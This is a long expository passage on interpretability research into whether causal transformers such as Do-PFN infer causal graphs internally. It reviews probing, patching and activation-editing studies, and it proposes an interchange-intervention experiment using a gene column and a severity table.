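Gupta and colleagues also trained probes to recover the coefficients of a linear formula, $z=\alpha x+\beta y$. Like a causal graph, the coefficients are a property of the whole table, not of a single row. When each pair of coefficients had its own table, the probes failed even on their training data. They succeeded when the team combined all the formulas in one large table and added a column indicating which formula applied to each row. The team suspects that the probes in the second case recognised the formula's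 signature rather than decoding the coefficients.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that TabPFN has no universal code for coefficients and may encode them differently from table to table. If Do-PFN's encoding of graphs also varies, a simple probe could miss them. But the probe may also have failed because of its input, which joined the activations of every cell into one long vector. For a table with 100 rows and three tokens per row, the vector would have 57,600 numbers, and the probe would have to learn to read rows separately for each position, even though a row means the same thing in any position. Swelam and colleagues' decoder pools information over rows, which may be why it works on new tables.

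### Graphs in attention and in the weights

In *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023) proposed an earlier method for inferring causal graphs from attention weights. They start from a linear Gaussian SCM, $X=GX+\Lambda U$, where $G$ contains the strengths of the arrows and $\Lambda$ scales the independent noise terms $U$. Solving for $X$ gives $X=(I-G)^{-1}\Lambda U$, so every variable is a weighted sum of noise terms. An attention layer also outputs weighted sums, $Z=AV$, where $A$ contains the attention weights and $V$ the vectors that the layer combines. If the entries of $V$ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the covariance of the outputs is $AA^\top$. They treat this as the covariance of the variables in an SCM and pass it to a standard causal discovery algorithm.

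For example, take a sequence of three tokens. The first and second tokens each attend half to themselves and half to the third, which attends only to itself. Then

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0&0.5\\0&0.5&0.5\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad AA^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.25&0.5\\0.25&0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first two tokens have a correlation of 0.5, but it disappears after controlling for the third. The algorithm therefore connects each of them to the third token and not to each other. It can't determine from these numbers whether the third token is their common cause or a step between them.

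Rohekar and colleagues prove that the true graph is among those the algorithm does not rule out, but the proof requires strong assumptions about the training data and the network, including that each output vector identifies its input token. They use the deepest attention layer and apply the method to sentiment classification and recommendations. The graph connects the tokens of one sequence, such as the words in a review. In a transformer with one token per cell, it would connect individual cells, and we would still need a way to turn it into a graph of the variables.

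More recently, Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, trained transformers to forecast several time series at once and tried to identify which series influence which. Attention scores worked fairly well in one-layer transformers but revealed little in deep ones, where each token's vector already mixes information from many others. Gradients, which measure how much a small change in an input changes the forecast, worked better.

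Suppose $X$ influences $Y$ with a delay, but $Y$ doesn't influence $X$:

$$X_t=0.5X_{t-1}+\text{noise},\qquad Y_t=0.8X_{t-1}+0.3Y_{t-1}+\text{noise}.$$

In a good forecaster, the gradient of the forecast for $Y_t$ with respect to $X_{t-1}$ is 0.8, and the gradient of the forecast for $X_t$ with respect to $Y_{t-1}$ is zero. Wang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the average squared sensitivity of the predicted distribution to a past value is positive exactly when that value is a direct cause. They approximate the gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation and keep the strongest inputs for each series. In their simulations, this usually recovered the graph at least as well as standard methods did, and its accuracy improved with more data.

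The theorem relies heavily on time order, which fixes the direction of every arrow. It also assumes that causes never act instantly, that the input window is long enough to include them all, and that hidden variables create no misleading links. The transformers found more false links as Wang and colleagues added hidden variables. The theorem applies to any model that forecasts the distribution accurately, so it doesn't depend on how a transformer represents the graph internally.

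Wang and colleagues train a transformer on data from the system whose graph they want, so its weights can encode the structure. Do-PFN uses the same weights for every table, so anything it infers about a particular table's graph must be in its activations. The gradient method also can't be applied directly to Do-PFN's queries. In the severity example, the probability that a treated patient recovers is 90% for a mild case and 50% for a severe one if severity is a confounder, and 66% and 50% if it is a mediator. The prediction depends on recorded severity under both causal structures, so a non-zero sensitivity doesn't reveal whether severity is a confounder or a mediator.

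### Why decodable information may go unused

A network's later layers may not use information that a probe can recover from an earlier one. Barez and colleagues give the example of leftovers from earlier processing. A probe may also pick up a feature that is only correlated with the property of interest. In the Do-PFN case studies, mediators vary much less than confounders, so a probe that seems to detect mediators could be measuring only how much a column varies.

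*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) reports signs that information in language models can become readable long before it affects the output. Xun studied six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points during training. After only 1,000 training steps, linear probes could read the variable needed for the answer almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every model. The models took much longer to give answers that reflected this variable. In the largest model, the AUROC of its own answer scores rose from 0.524, close to guessing, to 0.909 at the end of training.

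Xun then changed the activations along the direction the probe used and compared the effect with that of equally large changes in random directions. The effects did not detectably differ in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, the change pushed the answer the wrong way. About two of the 48 results would cross Xun's threshold by chance.

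The failed interventions are weaker evidence than the late improvement in the answers. Xun changed only one direction at one place in the network, and a model may use the same information along another direction or from several places at once. In the two largest models, measurement noise (about 0.03) was larger than the largest effect in the study (0.016). The tasks were also narrow, and Xun rates a replication in another family of models as weak. A small network trained on tables may not show the same delay. Still, the study gives a case in which an excellent probe score was a poor guide to what the model did with the information.

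Some arrows in a causal graph, such as one between two confounders, don't affect the adjustment, so a causal PFN could also contain information about them that it doesn't use. A probe might recover such an arrow perfectly even though the effect estimate doesn't depend on it.

### What a decoded graph would show in a causal PFN

Suppose a simple probe recovered the directions of causal arrows from Do-PFN's activations on purely observational tables, and was much more accurate than the same probe applied to the raw tables or to an untrained copy's activations. This would show that Do-PFN computes information about causal structure from the context before combining it with a query. It would also show that training on outcomes alone can produce such information. Probing Zhu and colleagues' TabPFN-CFM can't establish this second point, because its training explicitly rewards correct arrows.

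Even if a probe can read causal structure from Do-PFN's activations, the model may still map data directly to an effect, because that also requires some information about structure. The probe also wouldn't show that Do-PFN learned this information in order to adjust for covariates, since TabPFN's activations seem to contain some causal information even though it isn't trained to estimate effects. If a probe worked better on Do-PFN than on Dont-PFN, which has the same prior but is trained for ordinary prediction, that would at least suggest that training on interventions made the structure easier to read.

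A probe's uncertainty can also differ from the transformer's. Suppose that among simulated tables identical to the severity table, 70% come from the confounder model. Identical tables produce identical activations, so a well-trained probe will give the confounder graph a probability of 0.7. The probability will be the same whether Do-PFN averages over both graphs or always treats severity as a confounder, because it comes from the labels used to train the probe. To look for signs that Do-PFN settles on one graph, researchers would have to examine how its activations change as the evidence shifts gradually from one graph to the other.

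If the probe failed, that would be only weak evidence against the two-step hypothesis. Do-PFN might encode the graph in a form too complex for that probe to decode, or it might represent only which covariates need adjustment. Researchers could test the second possibility by training a probe to predict valid adjustment sets instead of arrows.

A successful probe would be most useful for showing researchers where to intervene, because it would identify a layer, a set of tokens and a direction in the activations that might represent the graph. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) uses activation patching to change activations in TabPFN-2.5. Researchers could similarly change the activations the probe identifies to match a different graph, then measure whether the estimated effect moves to the value that graph implies.

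## Changing internal activations and watching the answer

A probe can show that a network's activations contain information about a causal graph, but not that later layers use it. Researchers test whether they do by changing the activations during a run and measuring how the output changes. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment on Do-PFN, so the evidence again comes from other transformers.

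### Ablation, patching and edits

*Ablation* removes one component, for example by setting an attention head's output to zero or to its average over many inputs. If the prediction changes a lot, it depended on that component. The size of the change doesn't show what the component contributed.

*Activation patching* compares two inputs that differ in a controlled way. The researcher runs the network on the "clean" input and saves its activations. She then runs it on the "corrupted" input, but replaces one activation with the saved one. A restoration score measures how far the output moves towards the clean answer:

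$$\text{restoration}=\frac{\hat y_{\text{patched}}-\hat y_{\text{corrupted}}}{\hat y_{\text{clean}}-\hat y_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Suppose we add a gene column to the severity table in two ways, so that one table fits only the confounder graph (effect +0.10) and the other fits only the mediator graph (effect −0.14). If copying a vector from the confounder run into the mediator run moves the estimate from −0.14 to +0.04, it closes 0.18 of the 0.24 gap, a restoration of 75%. The vector then carries most of what made the two answers differ. That could be the graph or the measured correlation between the gene and the drug, which also differs between the tables.

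An *edit along a decoded direction* is more selective. A linear probe that predicts some property defines a direction along which its prediction changes. The researcher shifts the activation in that direction, or alters it by gradient descent until the probe's prediction flips, without changing the table. If Do-PFN uses a representation of "severity is a confounder" to choose its adjustment, flipping that representation on a table that fits the confounder graph should move the estimate from +0.10 to −0.14.

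If changing an activation moves the answer to the number that a different graph implies, as predicted, that is stronger evidence than a high probe score, because it shows that the output depends on the activation. Almost any large disturbance will change the answer, but few will move it to that number. Equally large changes in random directions provide a useful comparison.

Edits can still mislead. In a late layer, an edit may change the number the network is about to output without affecting which covariates it adjusts for. An edit may also create activations that no real table would produce. A failed edit, like most of Xun's, is also weak evidence.

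### Locating computation in TabPFN-2.5

The June 2026 study *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* applies ablation and patching to TabPFN-2.5, a later, 18-layer version of the ordinary predictor. It focuses on the attention across the columns of a row because information from different columns can combine there. This attention has three heads in each layer.

The researchers used two tasks. In one, the target was $y=ab+c$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ were independent features drawn from a standard normal distribution. In the other, the target was the square of the sum of 50 such features. To make the corrupted input, they shifted the values of some features, for example by adding 3 to ten of the 50. They then copied the output of one head at a time from the clean run into the corrupted one. In separate runs, they ablated each head.

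The table gives the largest ablation effect for each head, in standard deviations. The study numbers both heads and layers from 0.

| Head | $y=ab+c$ | Squared sum of 50 features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 (layer 13) | 0.023 (layer 15) |
| 1 | 0.016 (layer 12) | 0.035 (layer 17) |
| 2 | 0.076 (layer 0) | 0.074 (layer 16) |

Head 2's largest effect was about five times as large as any other head's on the simpler task and about twice as large on the harder one. Removing it mattered most at the first layer on the simpler task and near the last layer on the harder one. The researchers tentatively attribute this difference to task complexity and note that two datasets can't establish it. The difference is also smaller than it looks, because removing Head 2 at layer 0 had almost as large an effect on the harder task (0.066) as on the simpler one, though removing it at a late layer had a larger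 effect.

Patching gave different results from removing heads. On the simpler task, all three heads restored similar amounts (0.228, 0.196 and 0.228 standard deviations), and Head 2's effect was largest at layer 6 rather than layer 0. The two methods can disagree because removing a head that does the same necessary work in both runs changes the answer, while swapping its output between runs does not. On the harder task, inserting clean outputs from Heads 1 and 2 at late layers moved the answer away from the clean one by up to 25.5% of the gap, possibly because clean activations at that depth no longer fit with the corrupted ones around them.

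A head's attention pattern was a poor guide to its importance. At layer 0, Heads 0 and 2 both focused on few tokens, to nearly the same degree, but only removing Head 2 had much effect. So if researchers found a Do-PFN head whose attention matched the arrows of a causal graph, they would still have to test whether the estimate depends on that head.

The study also found that replacing all the activations at a layer with those from the clean run restored about 100% of the answer at every layer. This must happen however the network stores its information, because the later layers then have only clean activations to work from. The study describes the result as consistent with a highly distributed representation, but it is equally consistent with a localized one. In Do-PFN, the same swap would amount to giving the model the table from the clean run.

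The study also reports that ablating the token for $c$ changed the prediction by only 1%, and attributes this to $c$'s purely additive role. But $c$ accounts for half the variance of $ab+c$, so a network that predicts well must use it. The tokens may be mislabeled. According to the study, preprocessing turns the three features into six and appends a "fingerprint" feature, and the network then groups every three consecutive features into one token. The third token would then hold only the fingerprint, not $c$, which would explain why ablating it has so little effect.

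The researchers also tried to steer the network. They averaged the difference in layer-0 activations between ordinary inputs and inputs with $b$ set to zero, then added this average to the activations in new runs at various strengths. This had almost no effect on the prediction error. They suggest that TabPFN-2.5 works out the task afresh from each table and so has no fixed direction for "multiply" to inject.

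If the way Do-PFN stores graphs similarly depends on the table, an edit along one average direction could fail even though the network uses a graph. A simpler possible explanation for the failed steering is that the feature $b$ is positive as often as it is negative, so some of the difference between $b$ and zero cancels out in the average. This could partly explain why the averaged difference was about 300 times smaller than the differences for single samples. The experiment covered one task and one way of finding the direction.

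In both tasks, the features were independent of each other and the target was always a function of them. The researchers never varied the causal graph, so their results concern where TabPFN-2.5 does arithmetic and don't bear on whether it represents confounders or mediators.

### Editing a causal model stored in the weights

Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, did edit a representation of causal structure. They used SCMs with four variables, in which

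$$V_j=w_{jj}+\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}V_i+U_j.$$

$U_j$ is a small Gaussian noise term, and every weight $w$ is −1, 0 or 1. There are four constants and six possible arrows, so there are $3^{10}=59{,}049$ such SCMs. Only earlier variables can influence later ones, so each arrow's direction is fixed in advance.

Each SCM has a name made of four letters, such as "ARTQ". Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained a 12-layer transformer to predict the next token in two kinds of text:

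- A data string gives an SCM's name, up to two interventions and one noisy sample of the variables under those interventions.
- An inference string gives the name, one or two observed values and up to two interventions. It then gives the mean and standard deviation that each variable would have had under the interventions, given what was observed.

The inference strings require counterfactual reasoning, which means inferring the noise and holding it fixed, as the counterfactual version of DoWhy does. Suppose we observe $V_1=1$ and $V_2=1.2$, and ask what $V_2$ would have been if $V_1$ had been −2. If $V_2=V_1+U_2$, the noise was 0.2, so the answer is −1.8. If $V_2=1+U_2$, the noise was also 0.2, but $V_1$ has no influence, so the answer stays at 1.2. The network therefore has to distinguish the two SCMs to answer correctly.

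For 1,000 SCMs, the training text contained data strings but no inference strings. The network answered counterfactual queries about them as accurately as about the others:

| SCMs | Error in the mean: network | Error in the mean: constant guess |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of string in training | 0.017 | 2.340 |
| Data strings only | 0.016 | 2.237 |

These are average absolute errors, and the text records numbers only to the nearest 0.1, so the network was close to perfect. It never saw the answers for the 1,000 SCMs, so it can't have memorised them. Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude that it must have combined the causal structures it discovered with a general method for counterfactual inference. At the least, it must have stored enough about each SCM to answer a kind of query it had seen only for other SCMs.

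However, the discovery happened during training. The network trained on about 3,000 noisy samples from each SCM, ten in each of 300 rounds, and stored what it learned in its weights. At test time, the query contains the SCM's name but no data for inferring its structure, so the network retrieves what it learned about that SCM. It could not do this for an SCM whose name never appeared in training. Do-PFN, by contrast, must infer anything it needs about the graph from the table.

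Butkus and Kriegeskorte looked for the stored structure by training linear probes on the activations at the last letter of the name. Each probe had to classify one weight as −1, 0 or 1, so chance accuracy was 33%. For the arrow from $V_1$ to $V_2$, accuracy on SCMs not used to train the probe rose from 33% at layer 1 to 76% at layer 7. Accuracy reached 100% on the constant for $V_1$ but never exceeded 50% on the constant for $V_4$. The network's answers were far more accurate than one would expect from these figures, so it must hold information that these probes missed, perhaps in a nonlinear form or at later tokens.

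They then used gradient descent to change the activations at layer 3 until the probe's output for the arrow from $V_1$ to $V_2$ changed from 0 to 1. In the example from their two-page conference paper, the query for ARTQ is what would have happened if $V_3$ had been 0.9, given the observed values $V_1=-0.8$ and $V_4=-0.3$. The query fixes $V_1$ and $V_3$, so adding the arrow should leave them at −0.8 and 0.9, but the prediction for $V_2$ should depend on $V_1$. After the edit, the network's predictions matched the exact answers for an SCM with the extra arrow.

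This is the most direct evidence so far that a transformer can use an internal representation of an arrow to answer causal questions. It is much more convincing than a mere change in the output because the new output matches a calculated answer. But it is a single example, and oddly, the probe for this arrow at layer 3 was right only 40% of the time, barely better than guessing. Perhaps the later layers respond strongly to a direction that the probe reads poorly, or perhaps the example is unusually favourable. Finding out would require the success rate over many SCMs, arrows and queries, and a comparison with random edits of the same size.

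The experiment supports the second step of the two-step hypothesis, that the network uses a structure to compute an answer. It adds to Reuter and colleagues' evidence from user-supplied graphs because the network here learned its representation during training.

### Editing a belief that the network forms in context

*Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) edits a quantity that the network infers from its input. Its transformers have two layers, one attention head per layer and 4,051 parameters, so one can follow the computation almost completely.

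The data consist of groups of three symbols. Each group comes from one of three "contexts", each with its own set of six symbols, and contains one symbol for a cause $X$ and one for each of its effects, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, in random order. Each variable is either positive or negative. The cause is positive half the time, and each effect independently matches the cause with probability $p$, which is 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 depending on the context.

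If the context so far contains only effects, Bayes' rule determines the probability the network should assign to a positive cause. After one positive effect, the log-odds that the cause is positive are $\lambda=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. After two positive effects they are $2\lambda$, and after one positive and one negative effect they are zero. With $p=0.8$, the probability of a positive cause is 80% after one positive effect and 94% after two.

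Mohammadpour and Franke used three contexts, and in one of them they never trained the network to predict the cause after both effects. The network could learn to combine two effects only from the other two contexts. They trained 45 networks, with 15 random starting points for each choice of held-out context. On the held-out cases, the networks' predictions were much closer to Bayes' rule than a random baseline was, but the error was about ten times the networks' overall error. The networks were right about the cause after a single effect but not confident enough after two effects that agreed.

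Mohammadpour and Franke used patching to find where each network combines the evidence. They took pairs of inputs that differed only in the last symbol and copied attention outputs from one run to the other. Only one of the two attention layers mattered in each network, the first layer in 31 networks and the second in 14. That layer's attention depended on the positions of the symbols, not on which symbols they were.

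This layer roughly averages the vectors of the two symbols so far. The average's value along one direction, which Mohammadpour and Franke call the *belief coordinate*, is positive if the effects favour a positive cause, negative if they favour a negative one, and zero if they conflict. But averaging two pieces of positive evidence gives the same value as one piece, so the coordinate is the same whether the probability of a positive cause is 80% (after one piece) or 94% (after two).

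The network recovers the difference in its final normalisation step, which divides the vector by its length. The vector encodes both the belief and which variables have appeared. The vectors for the three variables sum to zero, so the average of any two is half as long as the third and points the opposite way. Suppose the variable part has length 1 after one effect and 0.5 after two, while the belief part has length 0.2 both times. Normalisation then gives a belief of 0.20 after one effect and 0.37 after two, which is nearly double. In the held-out context the vector shrank only 67% as much as in the others, which explains why the networks were underconfident there.

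This mechanism would be hard to guess from Bayes' rule or from the networks' answers. It suggests that researchers should not expect a causal PFN to store probabilities over graphs in one place. A probe at the belief coordinate would find the direction of the evidence but not its strength.

Mohammadpour and Franke then moved activations along the belief coordinate and checked two predictions, one for the cause and one for the effect that had yet to appear. Under Bayes' rule the two must move together:

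$$2P(Y_2=+)-1=(2p-1)\big(2P(X=+)-1\big).$$

With $p=0.8$ and one effect seen to be positive, the cause is positive with probability 80% and the unseen effect with probability 68%. If an edit raises the predicted probability for the cause to 94%, the prediction for the unseen effect should rise to 76%. Predictions for the unseen effect followed this relation closely across the networks and contexts, most accurately for $p=0.9$. The same edit changed the prediction for the cause more after two effects than after one, and the ratio was about what the normalisation step implies.

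In Mohammadpour and Franke's simplified formula for their networks, an edit multiplies both log-odds by the same factor. If that holds, the match can only be approximate, because doubling the log-odds for the unseen effect would raise its probability from 68% to 82%, not 76%.

A late edit could make the prediction for the cause look right by changing it directly, but it wouldn't also change the prediction for the unseen effect by the right amount, so checking both predictions guards against this problem. Similarly, if Do-PFN represents the graph internally, one edit to that representation should change its answers to many different queries about the same table, each by a calculable amount.

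The networks in this experiment infer whether a cause is positive or negative. They don't choose between graphs, because every group of symbols comes from the same graph, $Y_1\leftarrow X\rightarrow Y_2$. The data can't establish that $X$ is the common cause, because the graph $Y_1\rightarrow X\rightarrow Y_2$ can produce exactly the same frequencies. Mohammadpour and Franke acknowledge that the precise causal role of $X$ can't be recovered in their setup. The networks also never predict what an intervention would do.

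### Inferring the noise for an individual

In *Counterfactual Reasoning*, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which a transformer answers causal questions from linear regression examples in its input. The transformer must predict what the outcome for one example would have been with a different input value.

For example, suppose the earlier examples show that the slope is 2, and one of them has $x=1$ and $y=2.5$. Its noise is then 0.5, and if $x$ had been 3, $y$ would have been 6.5. One can get the same answer without writing down the noise, by adding the slope times the change in $x$ to the old outcome:

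$$y_{\text{new}}=y+2(x_{\text{new}}-x)=2.5+2(3-1)=6.5.$$

Miller and colleagues prove that a broad class of counterfactual questions reduces in this way to a transformation of the examples in the input.

Do-PFN needs a related ability to predict the correct 66% rather than 58% for the mild patient in the mediator example. Miller and colleagues found that language models can do their task, and that self-attention, the number of layers and the diversity of the training data drive performance in transformers. A 12-layer attention network trained on randomly generated SCMs has all three to some degree.

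They also report that the activations linearly represent the hidden quantity behind the examples, and that certain attention heads, which they call *noise abduction heads*, are central to the task. The linear representation is evidence from decoding, so it has the same limits as any probe result. Identifying important heads is more informative, but as in the TabPFN-2.5 study, it shows which components the network needs, not which causal structure they represent.

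The regression task has no causal structure to discover, because the input always influences the outcome and no covariate could be either a confounder or a mediator. A network could perform perfectly on this task and still be unable to determine whether the answer for the severity table is +0.10 or −0.14.

### How close each experiment comes

A direct test of the two-step hypothesis would need a causal structure that varies between inputs, a network that infers this structure in context, a causal effect as the output, and a change to the internal variable that represents the structure. The table compares the four studies on these points.

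| Study | Does the structure vary between inputs? | Does the network infer it in context? | Is the output a causal effect? | Did researchers change an internal variable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* | No | No | No, an ordinary prediction | They changed components, but steering towards a property failed |
| Butkus and Kriegeskorte | Yes, 59,049 SCMs | No, the name retrieves it from the weights | Nearly, a counterfactual mean | Yes, an arrow |
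| Mohammadpour and Franke | No, only the strength of the links varies | No, it infers the value of the cause | No, the next symbol | Yes, the belief about the cause |
| Miller and colleagues | No | No, it infers a slope and noise | Nearly, a counterfactual outcome | The evidence is a linear code and a set of important heads |

I count the counterfactual outputs as near misses because subtracting two of them gives an effect, just as a Do-PFN user subtracts two predictions. The more serious gap, in the second column, is that none of the four experiments covers discovering a graph from the input, the part of the hypothesis that distinguishes Do-PFN from a network that receives the graph.

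Wei and colleagues' transformers infer a varying structure in context, but they predict tokens and don't estimate effects. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's edit was made in a different network with different training, and a network can use a structure stored in its weights without being able to infer one from a table. The two results together therefore don't show that Do-PFN could perform both steps.

An edit also might not work on a graph that a network inferred in context. Mohammadpour and Franke's edits worked on a belief formed from the input, but in tiny networks that use nearly the same direction for all three contexts. An attempt to steer TabPFN-2.5, which is much closer to Do-PFN in design, along one average direction failed. If Do-PFN encodes a graph differently from table to table, researchers may have to patch activations between matched tables instead of adding a fixed direction.

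## How to test an effect-estimating transformer directly

A direct test of the two-step hypothesis would be to change the graph that a network inferred from a table and check whether the new estimated effect matches a prediction made beforehand. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a suitable theory, which treats a neural network as a causal model whose variables are the activations. A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the two respond to matching interventions in the same way.

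### Writing the hypothesis as an algorithm

For the severity table, the proposed algorithm has three steps.

1. Compute from the table $D$ the probability $b$ that severity is a confounder and not a mediator. This is the graph belief.
2. Compute from the same table the raw comparison $r$ and the adjusted comparison $a$.
3. Output the effect $\hat\tau=b\,a+(1-b)\,r$.

The original table has $r=-0.14$ and $a=+0.10$. This version of the algorithm averages over the two graphs. Rounding $b$ to 0 or 1 gives the strict form of the hypothesis.

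Now take two tables, a base $D$ and a source $D'$. In the algorithm, one can replace the base table's graph belief with the source table's and leave everything else alone. The output becomes

$$\hat\tau=b(D')\,a(D)+\big(1-b(D')\big)\,r(D).$$

The researcher copies the network activations that supposedly encode the causal graph from a run on the source table into a run on the base table. Geiger and colleagues call this an *interchange intervention*, and the algorithm gives the expected answer. For categorical outputs, the score is the share of swaps in which the network and the algorithm agree (*interchange intervention accuracy*). For numerical outputs such as effects, Geiger and colleagues define a graded version, which could be the average distance between the two answers over many swaps.

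An example from Geiger and colleagues shows how swapping activations between runs can reveal what a probe misses. A tiny network receives two positive numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Its hidden units compute $\max(0,x_1-x_2)$, $\max(0,x_2-x_1)$ and $x_1+x_2$, and it outputs half the sum of these three values, which always equals the larger number. Geiger and colleagues simplify this to an algorithm that determines which number is larger and then outputs that number. The algorithm matches the network's output for every input, and a probe could read from the first two units which number is larger. If we copy those two units from a run on (2, 6) into a run on (5, 3), the algorithm predicts 3, because the second number is larger in the source run. The network instead outputs $(0+4+8)/2=6$, because it adds half the difference from the source run to half the sum from the second run, without selecting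 either number. A causal PFN could likewise give correct estimates and contain a decodable graph without using the graph to select an adjustment.

### Finding the activations to swap

Nobody knows in advance which activations, if any, hold the graph belief, and it may be spread over many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced *distributed alignment search* for this problem. The method learns a rotation $R$ of the activation vector and swaps only a few of the rotated coordinates:

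$$h'=R^{\top}\big[(I-P)\,R\,h_{\text{base}}+P\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big].$$

The matrix $P$ keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero. With the network's weights fixed, gradient descent adjusts $R$ to make the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's predictions as closely as possible. The researcher then measures the match on new pairs of tables.

### A proposed experiment with one extra column

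The following design is a proposal. Apparently nobody has published a test of this kind on a causal PFN.

A direct test could train a small transformer the way Do-PFN was trained, on tables with four yes-or-no columns: a gene variant $W$, severity $Z$, the drug $T$ and recovery $Y$. Severity is a confounder in half of the simulated processes and a mediator in the other half. The gene always influences severity and affects nothing else directly. There are no hidden variables, and the simulator draws the strength of each influence at random. If the gene could also influence prescriptions directly, a correlation between gene and drug would no longer show whether severity is a confounder or a mediator.

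One can then fill in the gene column in two ways for the thousand patients in the severity table, leaving their drug, severity and recovery columns unchanged.

| Patients | Number | Carriers, confounder version | Carriers, mediator version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, took the drug | 100 | 34 | 10 |
| Mild, no drug | 400 | 136 | 160 |
| Severe, took the drug | 400 | 264 | 240 |
| Severe, no drug | 100 | 66 | 90 |
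| All | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |

Within each group, carriers are chosen at random, regardless of who recovered. In both versions the gene raises the risk of severe illness by 32 percentage points, and 330 of the 500 severe cases are carriers. In the confounder version, 59.6% of carriers and 40.4% of non-carriers took the drug, while in the mediator version 50% of each did. The 19-point gap is about six standard errors, so the graph can be identified from either gene column with little doubt. The two tables differ only in that column, but the correct effect is +0.10 in the confounder version and −0.14 in the mediator version.

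The first swap copies activations from the mediator version (the source) into the confounder version (the base). If those activations encode the graph the model inferred, the estimate should move from +0.10 towards −0.14.

The second swap uses the same source activations and a new base table, in which the recovery rates for mild and severe cases are exchanged. Mild cases now recover 50% of the time if treated and 40% if untreated, while severe cases recover 90% of the time if treated and 80% if untreated. These rates are medically implausible, but the network receives only numbers. The adjusted comparison is still +0.10. The raw comparison becomes $0.82-0.48=+0.34$, because most of the treated patients are severe cases, who now recover more often. The same activations should therefore raise the estimate from +0.10 towards +0.34.

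| What the swapped activations hold | First base table | Exchanged recovery rates |
|---|---|---|
| The graph belief | −0.14 | +0.34 |
| An instruction to lower the answer by 0.24 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| The source table's finished estimate | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Nothing relevant to the effect | +0.10 | +0.10 |

The first swap alone could succeed for trivial reasons, but no fixed shift of the answer can produce both results.

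This kind of network predicts recovery with and without the drug, so there are two more numbers to check. In the first swap, predicted recovery should fall from 70% to 58% with the drug and rise from 60% to 72% without it. In the second swap, it should rise from 70% to 82% with the drug and fall from 60% to 48% without it.

Predictions for individual patients can help separate a belief about the graph from a mere decision not to adjust for severity. In the first base table, the network should initially predict 90% recovery under the drug for patients recorded as mild and 50% for those recorded as severe. If the swap makes the network treat severity as a mediator, the averages for these two groups should become 66% and 50%. If it only makes the network ignore severity, both should become 58%. (The figure of 66% assumes that the simulator generates severity with a threshold on one random number,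 as in the original model.)

### Controls

Swapping activations between tables with the same graph should not change the estimate. If the source is a confounder table in which the drug's true effect is +0.30, the estimate for the base table should stay at +0.10. If it drifts towards +0.30, the swapped activations contain information about the effect size. Swaps in the reverse direction, from a confounder table into a mediator table, should move estimates of −0.14 and +0.34 to +0.10. Swapping the same number of coordinates in random directions would show how far an arbitrary disturbance moves the estimate.

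Even with these controls, the activations could still hold only the measured correlation between gene and drug, which later layers map directly to an effect. A similar problem arose in the 2023 study of distributed alignment search. One of its two experiments found a perfect alignment with a variable for lexical entailment (whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "animal"), but closer inspection showed that this representation could be decomposed into representations of the individual words.

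A fifth column, $Q$, could address this. Let $Q$ record whether a patient's hospital prescribes the drug freely, and let it directly influence only the drug. $Q$ is then independent of severity if severity is a confounder, but correlated with it if severity is a mediator, because the drug changes severity. A correlation between the gene and the drug, by contrast, points to a confounder.

Researchers could train the network on tables that have both a hospital column and a gene column, giving one of them so little influence that only the other reveals the causal graph. They would then copy the source activations from a table where the hospital column reveals the graph into one where the gene column does. If the estimate still moves to the predicted value, the network has a component that sets the adjustment regardless of which column revealed the graph, which a direct mapping from data to effect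 would lack.

### Choosing one graph or averaging over both

The same set-up can distinguish these two procedures if the source tables leave the graph uncertain. The experimenter can create this uncertainty by weakening the gene's influence on severity, without changing the other three columns. For yes-or-no columns and a suitable prior, the exact posterior has a simple formula, so the experimenter can choose source tables with known values of $b$.

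| Probability of a confounder in the source | First base table: averaging | First base table: choosing | Exchanged rates: averaging | Exchanged rates: choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 0.7 | +0.028 | +0.10 | +0.172 | +0.10 |
| 0.4 | −0.044 | −0.14 | +0.244 | +0.34 |
| 0 | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.34 | +0.34 |

The individual estimates matter more here than their mean. If a network always selects a single graph for each table, but its threshold varies slightly between tables, its average estimate over many tables would follow a smooth curve even though the individual estimates would cluster at the two extremes.

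Averaging is the better strategy under the training objective, so a well-trained network should match the averaging columns even without a swap. The swap would show whether this behaviour depends on an internal representation of the likely graphs that can be moved from one table to another.

### From a small network to Do-PFN

A positive result in the small network would show that training on interventions can produce the two-step procedure, but not that Do-PFN uses it, because the small network's prior contains only two graphs and makes the choice between them unusually important. Researchers could broaden the prior in stages, first by letting the columns change roles, then by adding columns, hidden variables and nonlinear equations. If the swaps stopped working at some stage, they would know which change to examine.

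Testing Do-PFN requires some changes to the design. The model handles only continuous outcomes, so a health score would have to replace recovery. Its prior also lets the gene column play any role, which makes a correlation between gene and drug weaker evidence about severity. Its estimates for the two versions might therefore be, for example, +0.05 and −0.06 instead of +0.10 and −0.14. It is fairer to judge the swap against the network's own estimates, so a swap from the mediator version into the confounder version should turn +0.05 into −0.06. If Do-PFN gives nearly the same estimate for both versions, a swap can't show a clear effect, and the test would need pairs of tables that do produce different estimates, perhaps because of their noise or curvature.

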